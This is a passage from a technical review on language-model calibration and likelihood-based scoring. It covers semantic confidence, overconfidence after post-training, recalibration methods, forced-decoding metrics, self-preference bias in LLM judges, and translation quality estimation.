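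$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,\bigl(w\,g(v) + 1 - g(v)\bigr)$$

The model therefore needs a good estimate of $g(v)$ from the first token on. This requires predicting which answer it is likely to give, whether or not that answer is right. That should be easy for the capital of France, but hard for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, but might not be when they reason step by step. The theory does not predict calibration for models trained with rewards, because the argument depends on the cross-entropy loss.

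Only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of the other steps and otherwise rely on experiments. Their argument also applies only to questions resembling the training data, so they would not expect calibration on, for example, a test built from common misconceptions.

### The tests by Nakkiran and colleagues

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. For each question, a model wrote 50 answers at temperature 1, as a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then grouped the answers by meaning, using simple text matching or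 another language model. The combinations of model, dataset and answer style gave more than 650 experiments.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower. Calibration didn't depend on whether the answer was a phrase or a sentence, which supports the theory, because a sentence can be worded in many more ways than a phrase.

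Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The first two were both trained with cross-entropy. This suggests that the type of training matters more for calibration than whether a model can follow instructions, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

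Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Their most frequent answer was almost always right on GSM8K, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If 60% of a model's samples for each question gave the right answer, its semantic confidence would be 60% and its accuracy 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

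Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Results were worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, though it covers only one model family and one dataset.

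These results do not show that the probability of a single output is calibrated. Semantic confidence is the share of many sampled answers that have the same meaning, and Nakkiran and colleagues needed 50 samples per question to estimate it.

### Later measurements of post-trained models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They gave MMLU exam questions to six pairs of base and post-trained models and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters A to D. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

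| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised the error by 0.13 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat format added another 0.03 to the error and 1.1 points to accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chat format added about as much error as post-training did, which fits the strong effect that Huang and colleagues saw in that model. The paper describes averaging the Brier score over all four options, but its highest scores are only possible if the chosen option alone was scored.

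*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examines the distribution of the letter probabilities as well as the ECE. Many post-trained models put almost all the probability on one letter for nearly every question, so the probabilities did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and they too put almost all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their final letter probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to test it.

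Rewarding a model for correct answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose that, given the information available to a model, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$, whereas expected cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this kind of training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers, and that raising accuracy and reducing calibration error push the model's parameters in conflicting directions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, which needs its own training.

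Free-form answers show the same overconfidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used average token probability as the measure of confidence for three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 to 0.34 on TriviaQA and 0.36 to 0.60 on three other sets of factual questions. The score is part of the problem because an average over tokens includes many easily predicted words and is not the probability of any particular event.

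Commercial models often do not return token probabilities, but researchers can still measure semantic calibration by sampling. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five such models and used GPT-5.4 to group the answers by meaning. The table gives their results on SimpleQA and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

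| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | HLE accuracy | HLE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9% | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.67 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of about 0.84 on SimpleQA but was right less than half the time. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models, and selecting questions this way can make models look overconfident. This is probably not the main explanation for the gap, because the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were calibrated on the same dataset.

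The table uses a method that avoids a bias in ordinary sampling. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, whichever appears more often in a set of ten samples will have an average share of 0.62. Wang and colleagues therefore chose the most frequent answer from half the samples and measured its share in the other half. This reduced the ECE by only 0.006 to 0.020, so the bias did not cause most of the overconfidence. Stated confidence had a higher ECE than this method in 12 of 15 comparisons.

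Müller and colleagues had post-trained and reasoning models write ten long solutions to each problem from seven datasets, and found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated even when problems needed many reasoning steps. This conflicts with what Nakkiran and colleagues found for step-by-step answers. One possible reason is that Müller and colleagues left out base models, which Nakkiran and colleagues had found consistently underconfident when reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues also had the models judge each option separately, so samples could differ only on whether that option was right or wrong. Their main summary statistic is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if every confidence score were 0.2 too low, although their calibration plots would show such an error.

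### Correcting a miscalibrated score

A developer with a set of answers already marked as right or wrong can learn a correction and apply it to new answers. Temperature scaling learns a single number $T$. For a confidence score $c$, it divides the log-odds by $T$ and converts the result back into a probability:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}} \qquad z = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $T = 2$, the average scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 in the opening example become 0.53, 0.63 and 0.81, and the ECE falls from 0.14 to about 0.04. The two higher bins are now nearly right, but the lowest bin, which was underconfident, is further off because a single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Temperature scaling learns only one number, so a few hundred marked answers may be enough to fit it. Platt scaling also learns a constant to add to the log-odds, which lets it shift all the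 scores up or down.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin, giving 0.65, 0.60 and 0.80 in the example. It can correct an error of any shape but needs enough graded answers in every bin. With 20 answers and a true accuracy of 0.6, the measured share has a standard error of 0.11, so the 0.65 in the lowest bin may be mostly due to chance.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting correction that never decreases as the original score rises. In the example, it would merge the two lower bins, where 31 of 50 answers were right, and give both 0.62. The highest bin would keep 0.80. This method also needs more data than temperature scaling, because it learns the whole shape of the correction curve.

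A correction that always increases with the original score, such as temperature scaling, doesn't change how answers are ranked, so AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio stay the same. It makes the score easier to interpret but no better at finding errors. Isotonic regression can create ties, as with the two lower bins here. Histogram binning can reverse the order, as it does here, where answers that originally scored 0.55 end up with a higher score than those that scored 0.75.

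Applying a temperature to every token can change which output scores higher. Suppose two outputs are one token long. The first token has a probability of 0.50, with one alternative at 0.50, and the second has a probability of 0.60, with forty alternatives at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the first stays at 0.50 and the second falls to 0.16. The first output now scores higher, even though the order of the tokens within each distribution hasn't changed.

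Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, used this kind of correction. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest loss on a set of reference answers, then sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. This method needs reference answers, but nobody has to mark the model's own outputs. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC of the entropy over the groups rose from 0.77 at temperature 1 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, and from 0.57 to 0.78 on questions about a passage. Calibration also improved on the two datasets without passages, where it had been poor. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from a change in the answers being scored, since the temperature affects what the model writes and they scored the most confident group. The single temperature worked better than Platt scaling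 of the logits or a learned temperature for each token, perhaps because the more flexible methods were fitted to filler words.

A correction fitted to marked answers from one set of questions may not suit another. When Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures with marked answers, the ECE on the four free-form datasets fell to between 0.02 and 0.13. But before correction, the same Llama model had an ECE of 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on SQuAD, so a correction that was right for TriviaQA would leave the model very overconfident on SQuAD.

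A developer who has no marked answers can use the better-calibrated base model. Tan and colleagues had the base model compute the average token probability of the post-trained model's answer. For Llama, this lowered the ECE to 0.03 on TriviaQA but only to 0.30 on SQuAD. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They asked models whether an answer was correct and read the probability of the reply "true". In post-trained models, presenting the same answer as the user's rather than the model's own lowered this probability by 0.16 on average and reduced the ECE by 0.10.

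Recalibration cannot restore a distinction between right and wrong answers that the scores have lost. If post-training has pushed almost every score to nearly 1, as Müller and colleagues found in many models, the recalibrated scores may match the model's average accuracy but will hardly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When the right output is itself a distribution

Some tasks have no single right answer, so a response's probability can't be the chance that it is the right one. If someone asks a model to flip a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" are equally acceptable, but each should come up half the time. Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks of this kind, including the die roll described earlier. Every response was valid, but the probabilities were often far from the correct ones. Both models always answered "heads", with a probability of nearly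 1. That was accurate as confidence that the response was valid, but far too high as the chance of heads, which should have been one half.

Telling the models explicitly to choose fairly or at random helped in some cases. For a random date, the average probability of GPT-4.1's response fell from 0.36 to 0.028, though the correct figure is about 0.003. But DeepSeek's probability for its chosen playing card rose from 0.6 to 0.994, when it should have been 0.019. Each version of a prompt had five responses, so the exact values are uncertain, but errors this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

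In other tasks, the user wants a probability for each of several possibilities, such as whether a patient's case is urgent or routine. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) first adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning. A model might give "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 when the prompt is reworded. The total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. Dixon then converts these totals into estimated probabilities for each possibility, using a correction learned from cases with known probabilities.

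Dixon tested the method on artificial cases in which the evidence determined the exact probabilities of three possibilities. Dixon ran two small OpenAI models on 520 cases each, using 240 to fit the correction and 100 to test it. The correlation between the entropy of the models' probabilities and the entropy of the true ones was −0.001 before correction and 0.74 after.

A simple correction can have such a large effect because it changes the probabilities of the possible answers relative to one another. Suppose a model choosing between two labels always makes the odds of "urgent" nine times too high. It gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, and 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1. The entropy of its output is therefore lower in the first case, although the true entropy is higher. Dividing the odds by nine corrects both cases, whereas rescaling the entropy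 alone could correct them only by reversing its order.

The models could choose only from a few fixed response codes, so the experiment does not show that the method works for free text. The results also depended on where the evidence appeared in the prompt. In a smaller test on 24 cases, paraphrasing the prompt left the corrected probabilities nearly unchanged in 94% of trials with one model and all trials with the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions lowered these figures to 71% and 81%.

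## Using a second model's probabilities to score text

A language model can compute the probability of a text it did not write. This is called forced decoding. The model takes a finished text and computes the probability of each token at its position.

To score a translation this way, one gives the second model the source sentence and, optionally, an instruction such as "Translate into English". The finished translation follows, split into tokens by the second model's own tokeniser. At each position, the model computes a next-token distribution from everything before it, and the program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, however low it is. The program then adds up the logarithms. For an instruction $d$, a source $x$, a text $y$ of $T$ tokens and a scoring model $\theta$,

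$$\log P_\theta(y \mid d, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid d, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the mean log-probability, as it does for a writer's own output. The model can process all positions at once because the whole text already exists, so scoring a text takes much less time than writing it. Forced decoding also works on text written by people or by commercial models whose interfaces return no probabilities.

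### Prism, BARTScore and GPTScore

*Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) introduces Prism, which scores a translation by its probability given a human reference. Thompson and Post trained a model to translate between 39 languages and then had it "translate" from a language into itself, so that it assigns high probability to sentences with the same meaning as the input. The table shows Prism's scores when the reference is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid."

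| Sentence scored | Least probable token | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | went (−0.26) | −0.13 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | attended (−2.01) | −0.57 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | Berlin (−10.34) | −1.06 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | school (−7.21) | −1.43 |

Prism ranks the correct paraphrase above the sentence with the wrong city. BLEU, which counts overlapping words, does the opposite, scoring the paraphrase 41 and the sentence with the wrong city 78. But Prism averages log-probabilities over all tokens, so a single error lowers the score less in a longer sentence. In a 44-token sentence whose other tokens had log-probabilities of −0.13, the same error would give a mean of −0.36, which is better than the paraphrase's score.

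The full metric averages scores from two directions, the translation given the reference and the reference given the translation, because the first alone penalizes missing content too little. A second version uses the translation's probability given the source, so it needs no reference. On data from the 2019 WMT campaign, the reference version beat or tied with every earlier metric on single sentences in all language pairs except English–Gujarati, for which it had no training data. The source version beat all the reference-free entries.

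The reference version did significantly better than the source version in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair in which Prism's model translated better than the best system it was judging. Thompson and Post infer that the model needs a reference only to judge systems stronger than itself. One language pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that a second model scoring text without references should be about as good at the task as the model that wrote the text.

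*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) extended the idea to summaries and other tasks, using the pretrained model BART. The scoring direction depends on what is being measured.

| Probability of | Given | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|
| the output | the source | faithfulness, fluency, coherence |
| the output | the reference | whether the reference supports the output |
| the reference | the output | whether the output covers the reference |
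| each, averaged | the other | overall overlap in meaning |

Only the first of these works without a reference text. BARTScore beat the leading metrics in 16 of 22 test settings. In one test, which involved picking the factually correct sentence from two summary sentences, BARTScore was right 68% of the time with the original BART and 84%, about the same as people, after fine-tuning on news summaries. It was less good at ranking systems that copy sentences from the source to make summaries. The scores also depended on irrelevant wording. Adding the phrase "such as" to the text raised their correlation with human judgements of German–English translations from 0.205 to 0.238.

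In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) put the quality criterion into the instruction. To judge fluency, for example, they computed the probability of a summary given the instruction "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary". They tested 19 models on 37 datasets. Adding the instruction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries by only 0.01 to 0.02, depending on the criterion. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on how probable the text is, whatever the instruction.

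A GPT-3 model trained on human feedback was worse at scoring text than an earlier one of the same size in most settings, though not on summaries. For whole dialogues, the average correlation was 0.14 with the newer model and 0.54 with the older one. Training that improves a chatbot does not necessarily improve its scoring, perhaps because it moves the model's probabilities away from the frequencies in human text.

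### Likelihood scoring since 2025

Two kinds of method have largely replaced these metrics. Translation researchers mostly use estimators trained on human ratings, such as COMET-Kiwi and MetricX. For most other tasks, the standard practice is to ask a language model to judge the text, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026).

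Plain forced decoding did badly when Dinh and Niehues used the translation model Tower to score other systems' translations from WMT 2024. Tower's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.058 with human ratings, compared with 0.377 for COMET-Kiwi. This is probably partly because Dinh and Niehues multiplied the token probabilities, which pushes most scores close to zero, and then measured linear correlation.

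Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, instead used log-likelihoods and rank correlations. On English–German translations from 2022, versions of Tower they had fine-tuned on good translations reached correlations of about 0.52 to 0.54. The two results are not directly comparable because the test sets differ, but the gap is a reason not to dismiss likelihood because of the 0.058 result.

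Wu and Monz also trained models to make their likelihoods follow quality more closely. GPT-4o mini wrote 16 translations of each source text, and a large version of COMET-Kiwi rated them. Training then raised the correlation between the model's log-likelihoods and these ratings. One of the trained models beat a smaller COMET-Kiwi on the English–German test. The method needs no new human ratings, but it depends on existing ones because COMET-Kiwi was trained on such ratings. For WMT 2025, Wu and Monz applied the method to Gemma 3 12B and submitted the mean log-likelihood of each translation as its quality score.

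Log-probabilities can also be used to rank models. In the Million LLMs track of TREC 2025, an evaluation campaign for search technology, entrants had to predict, without querying the models, which ones would best answer a new question. In *Discovering Expert LLMs via Next-Token Log Probabilities and Supervised Ranking*, Poerwawinata and Qiao used the mean log-probability of each model's earlier answers as a stand-in for quality. They graded an answer as good if its mean was above −1, middling if it was between −2 and −1, and poor if it was below −2, then trained a ranking program to predict these grades.

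These probabilities came from the models that wrote the text, so no forced decoding was involved. They were more comparable than usual because all the models shared one base model and differed only in the documents they could consult. The best submitted run scored 0.370 on a measure of the top ten places, where 1 is perfect. Ranking the models by how similar their answers were to the question scored 0.195.

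The program seems to have mostly learned a fixed ranking of models, because removing all information about the question lowered the score only from 0.364 to 0.359. So the result is better evidence that average log-probability can identify generally stronger models in such a pool than that it can match a model to a question.

### Which errors a second model can catch

A second model can help when the model that wrote the text assigns high probability to a false claim. If the first model has learned a misconception and gives it a probability of 0.95, a model with different training data might give it 0.05. But the benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes, and Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or because one learned from another's outputs.

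A second model helps little with false details that follow from an earlier mistake, because forced decoding puts that mistake in the second model's context too. It helps more with the first error, because it may give that error a low probability.

Forced decoding favours text that resembles the scoring model's own outputs. Most decoding methods select text to which the model assigns high probability, so a model will give its own outputs high scores. An equally good translation in a different style gets a lower score. Wu and Monz used one model as both translator and scorer, and found that it gave significantly higher scores to its own translations. They expect most likelihood-based metrics to have this problem.

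### The probability of a verdict

A judge model can also score a text through its answer to a question about the text. The score then comes from the probability of the judge's reply rather than the probability of the text itself. If the question is "Is this answer correct?" and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80.

Unusual wording lowers the probability of a text, but it doesn't necessarily lower the probability that the judge answers "yes". Several good wordings also don't have to split the probability between them, because the judge evaluates one text at a time and its verdict is a single token.

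For ratings on a scale, the usual calculation is an expected value. If $p_k$ is the probability of the token for rating $k$ on a scale from 1 to 5,

$$\text{expected rating} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k}$$

The denominator removes the probability of tokens that are not ratings. In this invented example, such tokens have 0.05 for both texts.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable rating | Expected rating |
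|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.96 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.77 |

For text A, the sum in the numerator is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.39 + 2.00 + 1.25 = 3.76, and dividing by 0.95 gives 3.96. Both texts would get a 4 if the judge gave only its most probable rating, so the expected value separates texts that would otherwise tie. However, it doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has the same expected value, 3, as a judge that puts all of it on 3. The expected value also adds little when a post-trained judge puts nearly all the probability on one rating.

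### Low perplexity and favourable ratings

Asking a model for a verdict does not fully remove its bias toward probable text. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) used expected ratings from Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 for sentences written from structured data and for grammar corrections. They subtracted the human rating from each model rating and correlated the difference with the sentence's log-probability. A positive correlation means that the model overrates probable sentences. For the sentences written from data, the correlation was 0.17 for Llama 2 13B and 0.38 for GPT-3.5. For the grammar corrections, it was 0.21 and 0.43.

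The bias was stronger for relevance than for fluency, which is closer to what likelihood measures. Adding eight strongly biased examples and their correct human ratings to the prompt lowered the correlation for the data task to 0.02 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 did not provide the necessary probabilities, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both judges. GPT-3.5 showed the larger bias even though its own probabilities were not used. This suggests a shared preference for ordinary-sounding text more than a preference for text familiar to one particular model. Length may also contribute, because the total log-probability falls as sentences get longer.

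Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that familiarity explains why LLM judges favour their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and scored each answer by the normalised probability of the verdict "A" or "B". GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. They measure self-preference as the difference between these rates, 0.520.

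Noisy votes could produce much of that difference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose it was really better in 95% of them and voters were wrong 10% of the time. About two thirds of the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes, and a judge that was always right would have a self-preference of 0.67. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes more generally that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, and subtracts a trusted "gold" judgement from each score to separate bias from real quality.

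GPT-4's perplexities were unavailable, so Wataoka and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation on six open models, using each as a judge. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Most of the judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so clearly more than people did. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was their own. This supports the familiarity explanation, although random voting errors would also make human choices look less sensitive to perplexity.

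Later experiments found that perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two answers to exam questions, sometimes in different languages. They compared the log-probabilities of the two verdicts with the difference in log perplexity between the answers. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, the correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more inclined to pick an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

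Pombal and colleagues tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs and divided this by the rate for unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. For nine open-weight judges, the ratio among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity was 1.48 on programming problems, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on following instructions. Low perplexity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the bias on programming, though a judge's own outputs may still have had lower perplexity than the others in that quarter.

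The largest ratio, about 20, was for GPT-5 on programming. GPT-5 writes good code, so its remaining errors are harder to spot, but the ratio was still 5.5 on tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed. A model that overlooks a bug while writing probably tends to overlook it again while checking. If so, some of the apparent favouritism is the model repeating its own confident error, which is a good reason to use a different model as the judge.

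### When a second model is worth its cost

Getting probabilities from the model that wrote the text takes almost no extra computation, whereas a second model needs its own memory and has to process every source and output. A second model is clearly worthwhile when the first model's interface returns no probabilities, or when the first model is so weak that its probabilities carry little information. A second model is also useful for comparing several systems, because every output is then scored with the same tokeniser and at the same temperature. The scoring model should not be one of the systems compared, or from the same model family as one of them.

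For translation, a trained estimator is usually a better use of the computation if its training data resemble the texts being scored. In Dinh and Niehues's biomedical test, COMET-Kiwi did worse than BoostedProb, which needs no training, but better than Tower's plain probabilities, whose average correlation with human ratings was 0.098.

A verdict token is often the better choice for checking a factual answer. The judge reads the question and answer once, as in forced decoding, and need not penalize a correct answer for unusual wording. A written explanation before the verdict takes more compute, because the judge has to generate it token by token. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without removing it, but this requires running five models on every output.

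## Results in machine translation

Nobody has collected human ratings for most language pairs, so translation researchers had a practical reason to find out how much they could learn from a system's own probabilities. Earlier collections of rated translations were of little use for this because researchers could not obtain the systems that produced them, and so could not recover the token probabilities. Fomicheva and colleagues solved this in 2020 by training their own systems for six language pairs, translating Wikipedia sentences, and having professional translators rate the results from 0 to 100.

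The table shows the Pearson correlation between each score and the ratings, on 1,000 test sentences per language pair. The signs are set so that a positive number means translations the score marks as better tend to have higher ratings. The trained estimator used BERT, an early language model, and learned from 7,000 rated translations per pair.

| Language pair | Middle half of ratings | Mean log-probability | Mean token entropy | Mean log-probability with dropout | Trained estimator |
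|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 50–92 | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
| Estonian–English | 41–89 | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Nepali–English | 23–49 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| Sinhala–English | 26–78 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| English–Chinese | 59–79 | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| English–German | 81–93 | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.259 | 0.273 |

The trained estimator beat mean log-probability on all six language pairs. But an older trained estimator, which also learned from the ratings, did worse than mean log-probability on every pair except Romanian–English. Mean log-probability was therefore competitive with some of the trained tools of the time, even though it takes almost no extra computation.

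### Why good systems have low correlations

The correlation for English–German is only a third of that for Romanian–English, mainly because nearly all the German translations were good. Half of them had ratings within a 12-point range, while the middle half of the Romanian–English ratings covered 42 points. Annotators rating the same translation differed by an average of 14 points for German and 11 for Romanian–English. Much of the variation that a score would have to predict for German was therefore disagreement between annotators. Averaging several ratings reduces this noise but does not remove it.

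A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a score equals the true quality plus an unrelated error, and let $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviations of the quality and the error. The correlation between score and quality is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If a score has an error of 20 points, its correlation with quality is 0.78 when quality has a standard deviation of 25 points and 0.37 when the standard deviation is 8, even though the score is equally accurate for any single translation in both cases. The trained estimator's correlation also fell, from 0.763 to 0.273, which suggests that the main problem was the narrow range of quality rather than something specific to probabilities.

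Sinhala–English had the widest range of quality, but mean log-probability reached a correlation of only 0.399 there, so the range does not fully explain the differences between language pairs. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the Sinhala and Nepali systems, which were larger networks trained on under 700,000 sentence pairs each, had overfitted their data.

They also tested other versions of the Estonian–English system on 400 sentences and found that the versions with better translations did not always have more informative probabilities.

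| System or decoding method | Average rating | Correlation of mean log-probability with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four models averaged | 61 | 0.538 |
| Standard model, beam search | 59 | 0.482 |
| Standard model, diverse beam search | 55 | 0.424 |
| Older recurrent network | 44 | 0.502 |
| Standard model, random sampling | 42 | 0.533 |

Sampling gave much worse translations than beam search but a higher correlation between probability and quality. The paper takes this as a sign that probabilities are better calibrated under sampling, although a wider range of quality among the sampled translations could also have raised the correlation. When the standard model was trained for longer, translation quality levelled off while the correlation kept falling, probably because a model that already predicts most of its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

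### Where entropy helps

Entropy was a better signal of quality than mean log-probability for the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, which had the least training data. It was worse for the other four pairs, though only very slightly for English–Chinese. This is likely because a flat distribution has different causes in weak and strong systems. A weak system often spreads its probability because it has not learned how to translate the phrase, so it translates the phrase poorly, while a strong system more often spreads it over several good wordings. Malinin and Gales used the strong-system explanation to account for surprisal's larger lead in translation.

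Six language pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, and the Nepali and Sinhala systems differed from the others in network size as well as in the amount of data. On the two pairs translated out of English, the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities was the best single-pass score, ahead of entropy and mean log-probability, with correlations of 0.264 for German and 0.301 for Chinese.

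### Averaging over dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. Fomicheva and colleagues left it on and computed the mean log-probability of the same finished translation $N = 30$ times, with a different random selection each time:

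$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{dropout}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar{\ell}^{(n)}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}^{(n)}$ is the mean log-probability in pass $n$. Suppose the full network gives two tokens a probability of 0.9 each. The first stays at 0.9 whichever values dropout removes, while the second gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three passes. Their average log-probabilities are −0.11 and −0.61, so dropout shows a difference in stability that the full network's probabilities don't.

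The dropout average beat plain mean log-probability on every language pair and came close to the trained estimator on four of them. Its largest gain was on Estonian–English, from 0.486 to 0.642. Running more than ten passes added very little.

Another version generates new translations with dropout on and measures how similar they are to one another. For the Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika, which the system had mistranslated as one about a silver thread and a candle, the new translations included "There will be a silver bullet and a candle from Tanzer" and "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." For a sentence the system translated well, the new translations differed only slightly, for example with "gap" in place of "split". This similarity score had the highest correlations of any method on Sinhala (0.513) and Nepali (0.600), but generating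 30 translations takes much longer than rescoring one. Both versions require access to the network, so neither works through an interface that returns only text and log-probabilities.

Dropout also made the score more sensitive to unfamiliar text. Fomicheva and colleagues compared Estonian sentences from the same sources as the training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences that were most unlike them. Mean log-probability was −0.440 for the familiar text (a typical token probability of 0.644) and −0.445 for the unfamiliar text (0.641), so it would have given users almost no warning of unfamiliar input. The dropout average fell from −0.592 (0.553) to −0.685 (0.504), a statistically significant drop. The test didn't compare human ratings, so it doesn't show how much worse the unfamiliar translations were.

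### Detecting hallucinated translations

A correlation over 1,000 ordinary sentences gives little information about rare, severe errors, which may matter more to a user than small differences in quality. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) searched for such errors among 1.3 million German–English translations, using several detection methods, including mean log-probability. For each method, they took the 250 translations it scored worst, plus 250 more from its worst 0.4%. Professional translators then labelled the 3,415 translations selected. Although the methods had flagged these as suspicious, 60% were correct and 31% had ordinary errors. The remaining 294 were hallucinations, meaning that their content was detached from the source.

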